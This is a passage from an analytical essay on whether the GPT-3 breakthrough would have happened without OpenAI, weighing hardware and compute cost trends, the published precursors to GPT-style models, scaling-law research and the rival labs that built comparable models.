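In the 2000s, researchers found that GPUs were good at these multiplications. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Hooker calls the arrival of this hardware a fluke. Without video games, cheap parallel computing might have come much later.

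This is a good objection to the claim that AI had to arrive when it did, but it has little bearing on whether the breakthrough depended on OpenAI. Gamers would have bought GPUs without OpenAI, which started in December 2015, when researchers had been training networks on GPUs for about a decade.

The use of GPUs for neural networks may also have been less of a fluke than it sounds. Hooker cites several groups that moved neural networks to GPUs between 2004 and 2010, so more than one of them probably had the idea independently, though the later groups may have read the earlier papers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies instead that researchers can influence the design of hardware as well as adapt to it. Google's TPUs, chips made for neural networks, are an example, but Google designed them after neural networks had proved useful on GPUs. Hooker quotes figures of two to three years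 and $30 million to $80 million to produce a new chip, and few companies would have risked that on a method that did not yet work.

By 2018 the hardware lottery was probably making the breakthrough more likely. The large labs all used chips that were good at multiplying matrices, and a transformer consists mostly of matrix multiplication. Ideas that need a different kind of chip are at a disadvantage. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that specialised hardware could lead the field to focus on transformers and neglect text diffusion, another way of generating text. Labs with similar chips were therefore more likely to arrive at similar models, with or without OpenAI.

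### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Cheaper chips explain only part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Each year, training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49, though the chip figure covers only the period since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the total growth. On a logarithmic scale, better performance per dollar accounts for about a quarter of the growth, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

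Spending on the largest training runs was already rising before 2020. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of these runs has grown by 2.4 times a year since 2016. Anyone who concludes from the growth of training compute that GPT-3 was due in 2020 is mostly assuming that developers would keep choosing to spend more.

One reply is that budgets do not have to grow for a particular model to appear. GPT-3 needed a fixed amount of arithmetic, so falling prices alone would eventually have brought it within any budget. This is correct, but the wait depends heavily on the budget. Suppose that no other lab would have paid more than $3 million for the final run. At 49% a year, the price falls from $12 million to $3 million in

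ln(12/3) / ln(1.49) ≈ 3.5 years

which takes us to late 2023. With a limit of $1 million, the wait is 6.2 years, until the summer of 2026. If some other lab was willing to pay $12 million at once, there is no wait at all.

In reality the price fell faster, by a factor of seven in two years if Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and OPT-175B are right. We can't assume the same rate for a world without GPT-3, though, because some of the saving came from software and know-how that other teams shared after GPT-3. Those teams might have been less interested in very large language models if nobody had shown them one that worked.

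A better reply is that spending is partly a result of cheap computing. Dynomight describes a feedback loop in which researchers try more ideas as computing gets cheaper, and promising results attract more people and money, which lead to better results. Scaling laws strengthened this loop because managers could use them to estimate what a larger budget would achieve. On this view, budget growth should not be treated as a separate cause.

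I find this convincing for the long run, but it doesn't

 settle how quickly the money would have followed. Hooker worked at Google and published her essay four months after the GPT-3 paper. She wrote that extra parameters were bringing smaller and smaller returns in many areas, gave GPT-3's training bill as an example of the cost, and compared the effort to building a ladder to the moon. She was only one researcher, but her essay shows that a well-informed person could look at GPT-3 and still doubt that larger models were worth the money.

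### Computing power that nobody used

A run can also be affordable for years before anyone attempts it. Dynomight makes the case with GPT-2, which probably took about 10²¹ FLOP to train. (The four estimates in the essay range from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹.) At its 2005 speed, BlueGene/L could have done this in

10²¹ / (2.8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 million seconds

or about 41 days. This assumes that the machine runs at its peak speed throughout. At 30% utilisation it would have taken four and a half months, which is still a practical length of time. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, more than 13 years later.

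The obvious explanations are that nobody had invented the transformer yet and that BlueGene/L belonged to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons lab. One of dynomight's readers also doubted that there was enough training text in 2005. The doubt is reasonable, because OpenAI collected GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Reddit only opened that year.

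Recent attempts to reproduce GPT-2 show how much of the difficulty was a lack of knowledge. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, has reproduced it several times. He puts the original cost at about $43,000, for 32 TPUs running for a week at $8 an hour each (quoted in Willison, 2026). His 2024 version took 24 hours and cost $672 (Tom's Hardware, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*). His later runs used nanochat, his program for training small chatbots (Willison, *nanochat*, 2025). The most recent figure is from the program's documentation (Karpathy, *nanochat*, 2025).

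| Date | Hardware | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (original) | 32 TPU v3 chips | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| 2024 | 8 H100 GPUs | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | 8 H100 GPUs | 12 hours | $288 |
| January 2026 | 8 H100 GPUs | 3 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | 8 H100 GPUs | 2 hours | $48 |

By January 2026 the cost had fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's rate for hardware would give a factor of only 16. The runs since 2024 all used the same kind of machine, so their twelvefold gain in speed came from better methods and training text. Switching to a different collection of text accounted for most of the last improvement, from 2.8 hours to 2. (Karpathy's tests for matching GPT-2 changed over this period, so the comparison with 2024 is approximate.)

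According to Karpathy's documentation, a run takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a twenty-fifth of dynomight's estimate for the original. BlueGene/L could have performed that much arithmetic in under two days. Training would have taken longer in practice because the machine lacked the low-precision circuits that modern training relies on, but computing power was clearly not the main thing missing in 2005.

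Dynomight thinks people mainly lacked the knowledge that the effort would pay off. He imagines survivors of a collapsed civilisation who have rebuilt the technology of 2005 and remember nothing about language models except that 10²¹ FLOP and a great deal of text are enough to make a useful one. Dynomight guesses that they would build one sooner than we did. He contrasts the development of language models with the moon landing. Engineers in 1961 knew the physics and what success would look like, whereas in 2000 nobody knew how to improve language models, what a good one would cost or how useful it would be.

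The feedback loop also offers an answer to this objection. Discovering GPT-2 required trying many ideas, most of which would fail, so paying for a single enormous run would not have been enough. Researchers could only try that many ideas once small experiments were cheap. (Karpathy now tests changes on a model the size of GPT-1, which takes about five minutes to pretrain.) The relevant date is therefore when many researchers could afford to experiment, which was much later than 2005. This explains the long wait for GPT-2 quite well, but it explains GPT-3 less well, because by 2020 several labs could afford both the experiments and the final run.

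Barnett and colleagues rely on a much shorter wait of two years for GPT-4. They infer that it began in about 2020 from Nvidia's revenue, but do not show the calculation. Nvidia's revenue is a guide to how many chips it sold to all its customers, but GPT-4 depended on how many chips one lab could bring together, and so on how much that lab would spend. At Epoch AI's rate, hardware equivalent to the $800 million worth used for GPT-4 would have cost about $1.8 billion two years earlier, a large sum but one that the largest technology companies had.

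The length of the wait also depends heavily on the choice of model. The wait was two years for GPT-4 but 13 for GPT-2, if we count from BlueGene/L. We should expect a short wait for GPT-4, because GPT-3 had already shown that the approach worked. And since OpenAI trained GPT-4, the two years measure how quickly OpenAI used the available computing, not how long its rivals would have taken without OpenAI.

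In his case studies, Cottier found that access to computing was the main obstacle for organisations trying to build GPT-3-like models, followed by expertise. But he makes an exception for Google's AI labs and DeepMind, the London lab that Google's parent company owns. These labs already had the computing power, engineers and data. In his view, they had not yet realised how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models improve with scale.

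## Whether existing machine-learning knowledge made the breakthrough likely

Google and DeepMind could afford to build a model like GPT-3, so it matters how much of the method they still had to discover. People who think the breakthrough was close to inevitable say very little remained. They argue that researchers had published every part of a GPT-style model by mid-2017 and that several groups were already combining them.

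The claim that existing machine-learning knowledge made the breakthrough likely is largely correct for the pretraining recipe of 2018. It is less clear for GPT-3, because researchers could know how to build a language model without knowing that a version a thousand times larger would be worth building.

### The parts and who published them

The oldest language models relied on counting. An n-gram model estimates the next word from how often each word followed the last few words in its training text. Most long sequences of words never appear in that text, so counting gives poor estimates for them. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) replaced the counts with a neural network that learns a list of numbers for every word. Words used in similar ways get similar numbers, so a network trained on "the cat slept on the rug" also learns something about "a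 dog slept on the mat". Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent had presented a paper with the same title in 2000, so neural next-word prediction was about 18 years old when GPT-1 appeared.

Attention came from research on translation. The translation networks of 2014 encoded a whole sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers, from which a second network wrote the translation. They translated long sentences poorly. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) let the second network use every position in the original sentence, with new weights for each word it wrote. The BLEU score for English to French rose from 17.8 to 26.8. The new model still used recurrent networks, which Google's researchers removed three years later when they designed the transformer.

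Pretraining followed in 2015, in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* by Dai and Le at Google. They trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the usual kind of recurrent network at the time, to predict the next word in unlabelled text, then used its parameters as the starting point for training on labelled examples. The error rate in classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 13.5% to 7.6%. OpenAI used the same method for GPT-1, apart from the type of network and the amount of text.

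Others were working along similar lines. Bahdanau and colleagues had already mentioned in passing that a large collection of text in one language might be useful for pretraining. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) describes how to pretrain both halves of a translation network as language models. *Semi-supervised sequence tagging with bidirectional language models* (2017) describes a system that labels the words in a sentence using the output of pretrained language models as extra information, and cites Dai and Le as earlier work.

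### Google's large models before the transformer

Google was also building very large language models before it had the transformer. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues trained LSTMs on a free public collection of about 0.8 billion words, introduced in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013). Their best single model had about a billion parameters and reduced perplexity from the previous record of 51.3 to 30.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 30 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words.

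They gave one part of the paper the heading "Size Matters" and reported that their best models were the largest that would fit in a GPU's memory. Reaching the best results took three weeks on 32 GPUs. Google's later measurements put the speed at about 1.09 trillion operations a second per GPU, so the training compute was roughly

32 × 1.09 × 10¹² × 1.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is about a sixteenth of dynomight's estimate for GPT-2, but more than the 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP that Karpathy's program now needs to match GPT-2. In early 2016, Google was therefore already using enough computation on one language model to train something like GPT-2 with the methods and training text of 2026, though not with those of 2019.

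These models produced text that was grammatical but not very sensible. One sample included the sentence "About 800 people gathered at Hever Castle on Long Beach", although Hever Castle is in the English countryside. The researchers had generated the sample from several models combined and removed short and politically incorrect sentences. Jozefowicz and colleagues also noted that language models pick up knowledge from their training text, and that models trained on film subtitles could answer simple questions about the colours of objects or facts about people.

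A year later, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, trained models with up to 137 billion parameters, not far below GPT-3's 175 billion. They divided most of each model into as many as 131,072 small networks called experts, and trained another network to choose a few experts for each word. Only the chosen experts ran, which kept the amount of computation low. They trained on 100 billion words of news and wrote that their goal was a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion words, which they thought should be possible with more hardware.

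The model was less close to GPT-3 than its number of parameters suggests. It used about 8 million multiplications and additions per word, not counting its final layer, so training took around 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. GPT-3 took more than 60,000 times as much. Adding experts also eventually stopped helping. The version with 68 billion parameters had a perplexity 39% below that of an ordinary LSTM using the same amount of computation, but the largest version did worse, possibly because each expert saw too little of the text.

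These papers are good evidence that researchers at Google wanted much larger language models before OpenAI had published any GPT model, though mainly to improve perplexity and translation. Neither team tested whether a large enough model would attempt new tasks from a prompt, the ability that later made GPT-3 interesting.

### Four systems in nine months

In 2018, four teams published systems that pretrained a network on general text and then applied it to many language tasks.

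| Month | System | Developers | Pretraining | Use on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | ULMFiT | Jeremy Howard of fast.ai and Sebastian Ruder, a researcher in Ireland | LSTM, next word | Fine-tune the whole network |
| February | ELMo | Allen Institute for AI and University of Washington | LSTMs, next word and previous word | Feed the output to a separate network built for the task |
| June | GPT-1 | OpenAI | Transformer, next word | Fine-tune the whole network |
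| October | BERT | Google | Transformer, hidden words | Fine-tune the whole network |

The citations show a good deal of borrowing behind what looks like a clear case of multiple discovery. ULMFiT and ELMo are the most independent pair. They came out about four weeks apart, too close together for either team to have started from the other's paper. But both teams cite Dai and Le. ELMo also grew out of the 2017 work on labelling words, which had the same lead researcher and used a language model that Jozefowicz and colleagues had released publicly.

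The GPT-1 paper cites Dai and Le, ULMFiT and ELMo, and lists the first two among the work closest to its own. In January 2018, Peter Liu and colleagues at Google published *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, in which they removed the half of the transformer that reads the source text and used the other half to predict one word after another. GPT-1 uses the same kind of network, and the GPT-1 paper cites Liu's paper for it.

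BERT came last and cites all three of the others. Its developers made one version the same size as GPT-1 to compare the two. BERT is therefore weak evidence of what Google would have done if GPT-1 had never appeared. Liu's paper is better evidence, because it shows that Google had a transformer that predicted the next word and wrote fluent paragraphs five months before GPT-1. Google had also published the pretraining method more than two years earlier, so the only remaining step was to combine them.

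OpenAI had been moving towards GPT-1 on its own for at least a year. In April 2017, two months before the transformer paper, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever published *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network for a month to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although they had given the network no labels. After they added a small amount of labelled data, the system set a record on a standard sentiment test. Radford was later the lead author of the GPT-1 paper.

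This "sentiment neuron" probably gave OpenAI its own reason to believe in next-word prediction, so GPT-1 was more than an improved ULMFiT. But the work behind the neuron was not independent of Google. Jozefowicz had led Google's large-model study a year earlier, and Sutskever, who had helped with it, had left Google to co-found OpenAI. If nobody had founded OpenAI, both men might well have continued this research at Google.

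On this evidence, the 2018 recipe would probably have appeared within a year or so without OpenAI. ULMFiT and ELMo already existed, and replacing their LSTMs with a transformer was an obvious thing to try. It is less certain that the winning version would have predicted the next word. Researchers preferred BERT's method of filling in hidden words, and BERT did better than GPT-1 on the tests they cared about. Without GPT-1, they might have had no prominent example of a transformer trained to predict the next word.

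### What Baidu measured in 2017

Building GPT-3 also required a reason to expect that a much larger model would be better. The Chinese company Baidu published the first broad evidence for this more than two years before OpenAI published its scaling laws.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years of GPU time to measure how error falls as training data grows. They shuffled each data set and cut it into pieces of increasing size, each roughly twice as large as the last. For every piece, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on data the model had not seen. On logarithmic axes, the results fell on straight lines in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The error was proportional to

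m^β

where m is the amount of training data and β is a negative exponent that depends on the task. If the line continued indefinitely, halving the error would take 2^(−1/β) times as much data.

| Task | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (loss) | −0.350 | 7 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 220 times |
| Language modelling, by character | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
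| Language modelling, by word | −0.066 | 36,000 times |

The best model size also grew predictably with the data, though more slowly. For Hestness and colleagues' main LSTM language models, ten times as much text called for about five times as many parameters. They concluded that computing power would continue to matter and that a lab could use such curves to estimate how much computing power it would need for a given accuracy, which is most of the reasoning behind the scaling bet.

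The study got some attention. Adrian Colyer, who summarised computer science papers on his blog, wrote in *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018) that it had "far-reaching implications that could even impact company strategies". Hestness's talk *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)* (2018) was on the programme of an industry conference in San Francisco that September. Yet no company seems to have responded by training an enormous language model.

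Nobody has properly investigated why, but the paper suggests some reasons. Language modelling improved least with more data of any task in it. A manager using the results to decide what to fund would have chosen images or speech, and Hestness and colleagues warned that language models would need far more data to improve significantly. There were also practical obstacles, as their largest runs often exhausted a GPU's memory and the longest took six weeks.

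They also presented the curves as a tool for finding faults in training, setting accuracy targets and planning hardware. The paper contains no generated text and no test of what a model with a lower loss could do. The formula OpenAI's researchers published in 2020 did not show what such a model could do either, but by then they had seen GPT-2 write coherent paragraphs.

The Baidu study weakens the idea that only OpenAI could have discovered scaling laws. Researchers at Bell Labs extrapolated learning curves from small training sets as early as 1993. In September 2019, a few months before OpenAI's paper, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published a formula that predicted error from model size and data size together. In his thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), Rosenfeld describes the Baidu study as the most relevant earlier work.

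OpenAI's scaling law was not fully independent of Baidu's. Kaplan and colleagues cite the Baidu study by Hestness and colleagues. One of Kaplan's co-authors, Dario Amodei, had worked at Baidu, where he was the lead author of a 2016 paper on speech recognition that Hestness and colleagues list among their forerunners. Still, the Baidu result was public for two and a half years before GPT-3, and other labs could have acted on it in that time but did not. That is a good reason to doubt that publishing a scaling law is enough to start a race.

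### Whether the transformer depended on Google

Every GPT model uses the transformer, which a team at Google designed. If that team had failed or Google had kept the design secret, the breakthrough might have come later. This would weaken the claim that the breakthrough was inevitable, but it has little bearing on how important OpenAI was.

Other teams were also trying to build translation systems that didn't read a sentence one word at a time. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, cites two earlier examples, one from DeepMind and one from Facebook. Both used convolution, a technique borrowed from image recognition that combines information from neighbouring positions. Facebook published its system in May 2017, a month before the transformer paper. Facebook's system scored 25.2 BLEU from English to German, while the smaller transformer scored 27.3 with about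 a third of the training compute. Several groups had also tried attention between the words of a single sentence, usually as an addition to a recurrent network.

A fast, parallel replacement for recurrent networks was very likely to arrive in 2017 even without Google. It is harder to judge whether someone else would soon have built one entirely out of attention. The title *Attention Is All You Need* reflects how surprising it was that attention worked on its own. Facebook's researchers were fairly close to this design, since they already used attention between the two languages in translation, but nobody published the same design independently.

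### Whether a recurrent network would have been enough

If nobody had found the transformer for several more years, LSTMs would probably have been good enough for the pretraining recipe of 2018, since ULMFiT and ELMo used them. OpenAI tested this directly in the GPT-1 paper. The full system averaged 74.7 across a set of language tasks, compared with 69.1 with an LSTM in place of the transformer and 59.9 with the transformer but without pretraining. At that size, pretraining raised the average far more than the transformer did.

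The difference between LSTMs and transformers grows with scale. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted words near the beginning of a passage about as well as transformers did, but gained little from text more than about a hundred tokens back. A model that makes poor use of a long prompt would be poorly suited to GPT-3's few-shot learning.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the difference in more detail. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text and fitted a scaling law to each family. With C for training compute, and after subtracting 1.9 for the loss that they estimate no model could avoid, they found

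modern transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

2017-style transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Increasing compute tenfold lowers the remaining loss by about 19% for the modern transformer and 14% for the LSTM, so the LSTM falls further behind as compute budgets grow. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach the weaker of two performance levels, and 29 times as much to reach the stronger one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 77 at 2017 compute budgets and, using an older style of transformer, 352 at 2023 budgets.

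Their formulas allow a rough calculation for GPT-3. An LSTM trained with GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP would have a remaining loss of about 1.06. A 2017-style transformer reaches the same loss with 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, slightly less than dynomight's estimate for GPT-2. So a lab that spent GPT-3's budget on an LSTM would have got something like GPT-2. An LSTM would have needed about 4,000 times GPT-3's compute to match it, which would have cost almost $50 billion at Cottier's estimate of $12 million for the original run.

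These numbers are very uncertain because the largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and GPT-3's compute is around a million times beyond the range tested. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the result. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements in their study, including the transformer, made training 3,360 times more efficient at 2023 budgets. When they changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, that estimate ranged from 485 to almost 36,000.

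The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. But their training passages were only 128 tokens long, which probably hides some of the transformer's advantage with long text.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of 103 transformers and 127 other models, gives a much lower estimate. By that estimate, the transformer reduces the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of general algorithmic progress. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60 to the same research.) At Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, cheaper chips would make up for a factor of seven in about five years and a factor of 77 in about eleven. Larger budgets would shorten the wait, but even on the low estimate the transformer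 made an important difference to when GPT-3 arrived.

Newer designs show that architectures other than the transformer also work. RWKV, a recurrent network from 2023 with up to 14 billion parameters, performed about as well as transformers of similar size. Mamba, published the same year by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, also reads text in order while keeping a summary of fixed size, but researchers can train it in parallel. In 2024, a team at Nvidia compared Mamba models with a transformer at 8 billion parameters. The Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but were worse at copying from the prompt and learning from examples in it. A Mamba hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 of the team's standard tests.

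A different network could therefore have supported a powerful language model, though possibly with weaker few-shot learning. But researchers developed these designs six years after the transformer, when they already knew that large language models were valuable and had good transformers to compare against. The designs are better evidence that an alternative was possible than that anyone would have found one by 2020.

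### Parts that look obvious afterwards

A serious objection to any history like this one is that it relies on hindsight. We know which papers mattered because we know how GPT-3 works, but researchers in 2016 had thousands of papers to choose from, and most of the promising ideas in them led to little progress.

A careful reader of Dai and Le's paper in 2015 could easily have concluded that next-word prediction was the weaker of the two methods it tested. People now remember the paper for next-word prediction, but in the rival method, a network was trained to reproduce a passage it had just read. On the film reviews, the rival had a slightly lower error rate (7.2% against 7.6%). On a second set of reviews, next-word pretraining did worse than no pretraining (21.7% against 20.3%). It did best at sorting newsgroup messages by topic, but only by 0.3 percentage points. Dai and Le suspected that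 next-word prediction taught a network only about the next few words, and they chose the rival method for their experiments with extra unlabelled text.

Scale makes this worse, because researchers with small budgets may drop an improvement that is modest in small models before learning that it is large in big ones. Gundlach and colleagues give this warning about the transformer. Shazeer and colleagues had a large budget but spent it on sparse models with huge numbers of parameters, a quite different approach from GPT-3, which uses every parameter for every word.

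But some researchers wrote down their expectations in advance, so hindsight can't be the only reason the breakthrough looks likely. In 2016, Jozefowicz and colleagues argued that a very good model of language would require large models and a great deal of data. Shazeer and colleagues announced their trillion-parameter goal in January 2017, and the Baidu study followed in December. The parts also came together quickly compared with those of the maser, which took more than 30 years. Seven months after the transformer paper, Google had a version that only predicted the next word. Five months later, OpenAI had pretrained and fine-tuned one.

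The objection is much stronger for GPT-3's ability to learn from its prompt. The closest forerunner was probably a Salesforce project of June 2018, in which Bryan McCann and colleagues phrased ten language tasks as questions and trained one network to answer them all. They still used labelled examples of every task. GPT-2 was the first serious research result to suggest that a network might pick up such tasks just by predicting enough ordinary text, though it was not very good at them.

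## Which other labs built comparable models, and how independently

After GPT-2, any lab with enough computers could have trained a much larger model to see whether it would learn tasks from its prompt. People who think GPT-3 was close to inevitable argue that several organisations had the money, the staff and a motive to do this. About ten developers other than OpenAI had trained comparable models by the summer of 2022, so OpenAI had no ability that everyone else lacked. But almost all of them finished long after the GPT-3 paper had shown what to build, so their success is weak evidence of what they would have done without that paper.

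### Large models before GPT-3

Other companies published four large language models in the nine months before the GPT-3 paper. The chip maker Nvidia published the first, Megatron-LM, in September 2019. Its researchers took GPT-2's design, made the model about five times larger and worked out how to split it among hundreds of GPUs. Microsoft used their technique for Turing-NLG, a next-word predictor with 17 billion parameters. It was the largest language model that used all its parameters for every word when it came out in February 2020.

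Google's T5, from October 2019, was closer to BERT than to GPT. Google trained it to restore missing stretches of text, then fine-tuned it on labelled examples. A fine-tuned version of T5 beat GPT-3 on Natural Questions despite being smaller, so Google had some reason to think fine-tuning was a better use of its computers than training a giant model.

Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG each took about a tenth of GPT-3's training compute or less. Meena, a chatbot that Google published in January 2020, four months before GPT-3, took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, more than a third of GPT-3's compute. In the text of *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) count only two models published in 2020 with more than 10²³ FLOP, of which Meena was the first, but their list of main findings gives 11 for that year.

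Google spent this compute very differently. Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters, so by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, it processed about

1.1 × 10²³ / (6 × 2.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 7 × 10¹² tokens

Google trained Meena on more than 20 times as many words as OpenAI used for GPT-3, counting repeats. It had about 40 billion words of social media conversations, so the model went over the same text more than a hundred times. A formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to web text suggests that Meena's smaller size limited its performance. A model of that size cannot get below a loss of about 2.2, however much text it is trained on, while one of GPT-3's size can reach about 1.6.

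Whether Google had already built a GPT-3-like model depends on which version of Cottier's definition is used. The version in his summary for Rethink Priorities requires a dense next-word predictor trained with at least 10²³ FLOP, and Google's Meena just about qualifies. The cover sheet of his database requires compute comparable to GPT-3's or greater, and a longer version adds that the amount of training text should roughly follow the scaling laws. Meena doesn't meet the training-text requirement. Cottier's survey also didn't consider Meena, because he left out models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, assuming they were unlikely to reach the threshold.

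Meena shows that Google was able and willing to put the necessary computing power into a single language model before it had seen GPT-3. But Google chose to train a small model that could only chat, so Meena was clearly not equivalent to GPT-3.

Of these four models, T5 and Meena are better evidence of independent development than Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG. Megatron-LM started from GPT-2, and Turing-NLG relied on Megatron-LM. Microsoft, which built Turing-NLG, was also OpenAI's partner and supplied the computers for GPT-3. Rahman and colleagues call Meena "GPT-inspired", but they don't explain why, and Google had its own history in this area. Quoc Le, one of Meena's developers, had co-written the 2015 paper on next-word pretraining and another that year on neural networks that hold conversations.

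### Comparable models after GPT-3

Cottier surveyed the models other developers announced after GPT-3 and found 13, apparently including GPT-3 itself, that plausibly met his definition by September 2022. The table below lists most of them, the earlier models, and two later ones that fell short of his threshold.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Finished training | Published | Training compute (FLOP) |
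|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8 | Unknown | Sep 2019 | 8 × 10²¹ |
| T5 | Google | 11 | Unknown | Oct 2019 | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Meena | Google | 2.6 | Unknown | Jan 2020 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 | Unknown | Feb 2020 | 1.6 × 10²² |
| **GPT-3** | OpenAI | 175 | Oct 2019 (a guess) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and partners | 207 | Oct 2020 | Apr 2021 | 5 × 10²² |
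| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | Dec 2020 | Dec 2021 | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 | By May 2021 | May 2021 | 5 × 10²³ (uncertain) |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 | Jun 2021 | Aug 2021 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | Jul 2021 | Oct 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245 | Jul 2021 | Oct 2021 | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | 260 | Sep 2021 | Dec 2021 | Similar to GPT-3 |
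| PaLM | Google | 540 | Nov 2021 | Apr 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 | Jan 2022 | Feb 2022 | 5–9 × 10²² |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 | Jan 2022 | May 2022 | 4 × 10²³ |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 | Jul 2022 | Jul 2022 | 4 × 10²³ |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | 130 | Jul 2022 | Aug 2022 | 3 × 10²³ |

Most of the training dates are Cottier's estimates, and some could be off by several months. Cottier warns that his database is incomplete and that its sources are not always the most reliable. The compute figures for Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM come from Epoch AI. Several of the other compute figures are rough calculations from the size of the model and the amount of text, or from the number of chips and the training time.

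HyperCLOVA, a Korean model from the internet company Naver, shows how uncertain these comparisons are. One online database lists its training compute as 5.4 × 10²² FLOP without giving a source. Naver's announcement mentions 204 billion parameters and 560 billion tokens, which would take 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twelve times as much. Cottier estimates 5 × 10²³ FLOP but is only 50% confident that HyperCLOVA was at least as capable as GPT-3.

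PanGu-alpha, a Chinese model by Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and others, had more parameters than GPT-3, but Cottier is 90% confident that it was clearly less capable. Its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion, so it used a sixth of the compute. He does not know whether they stopped there because they ran out of time, ran out of money or hit a technical problem they could not fix.

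### Seven months or twenty-three

Cottier's two main findings, both easy to misread, are that another lab had a better model seven months after GPT-3 and that the first successful replication took 23 months.

The better model was Gopher, which DeepMind trained for 920 hours in November and December 2020. It beat the best earlier results on 100 tasks, 81% of those in the comparison. The seven months run from the publication of GPT-3 to the end of Gopher's training. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, about 14 months before Gopher's training ended. DeepMind didn't publish Gopher for another year, so the two papers appeared over 18 months apart.

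These delays also explain an apparent contradiction in the summary for Rethink Priorities. According to the summary, DeepMind produced Gopher in December 2020, but rivals produced comparable models "as early as May 2021", even though Gopher is on Cottier's list of those models. May 2021 is when Naver announced HyperCLOVA, the first model on the list that the public heard about.

The replication was Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022. Cottier counts a model as a replication if it has the same design and scores within 2% of the original on the same tests. OPT-175B only just passed, with accuracy about 2% lower on average across 14 tests. Users soon complained that it was much worse than GPT-3 in practice, and Cottier later wrote that he probably would not have classed it as successful if he had started the project at that later point. Under that stricter standard, nobody had knowingly replicated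 GPT-3 by September 2022.

The 23 months are a poor measure of how long a capable lab needed to build a comparable model, because most of OpenAI's rivals were not trying to copy GPT-3. Researchers get more attention for a larger model, or for one in another language, than for repeating someone else's work. DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM were much larger than GPT-3 and surpassed it. AI21 Labs gave Jurassic-1 a bigger vocabulary, and Naver, Inspur and Baidu worked in Korean or Chinese.

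### What held the others back

Some organisations wanted a model like GPT-3 but could not build one. Cottier is 85% confident that every known GPT-3-like model came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, or from a partnership that included such a company. Academics, small groups and government labs had not built one alone.

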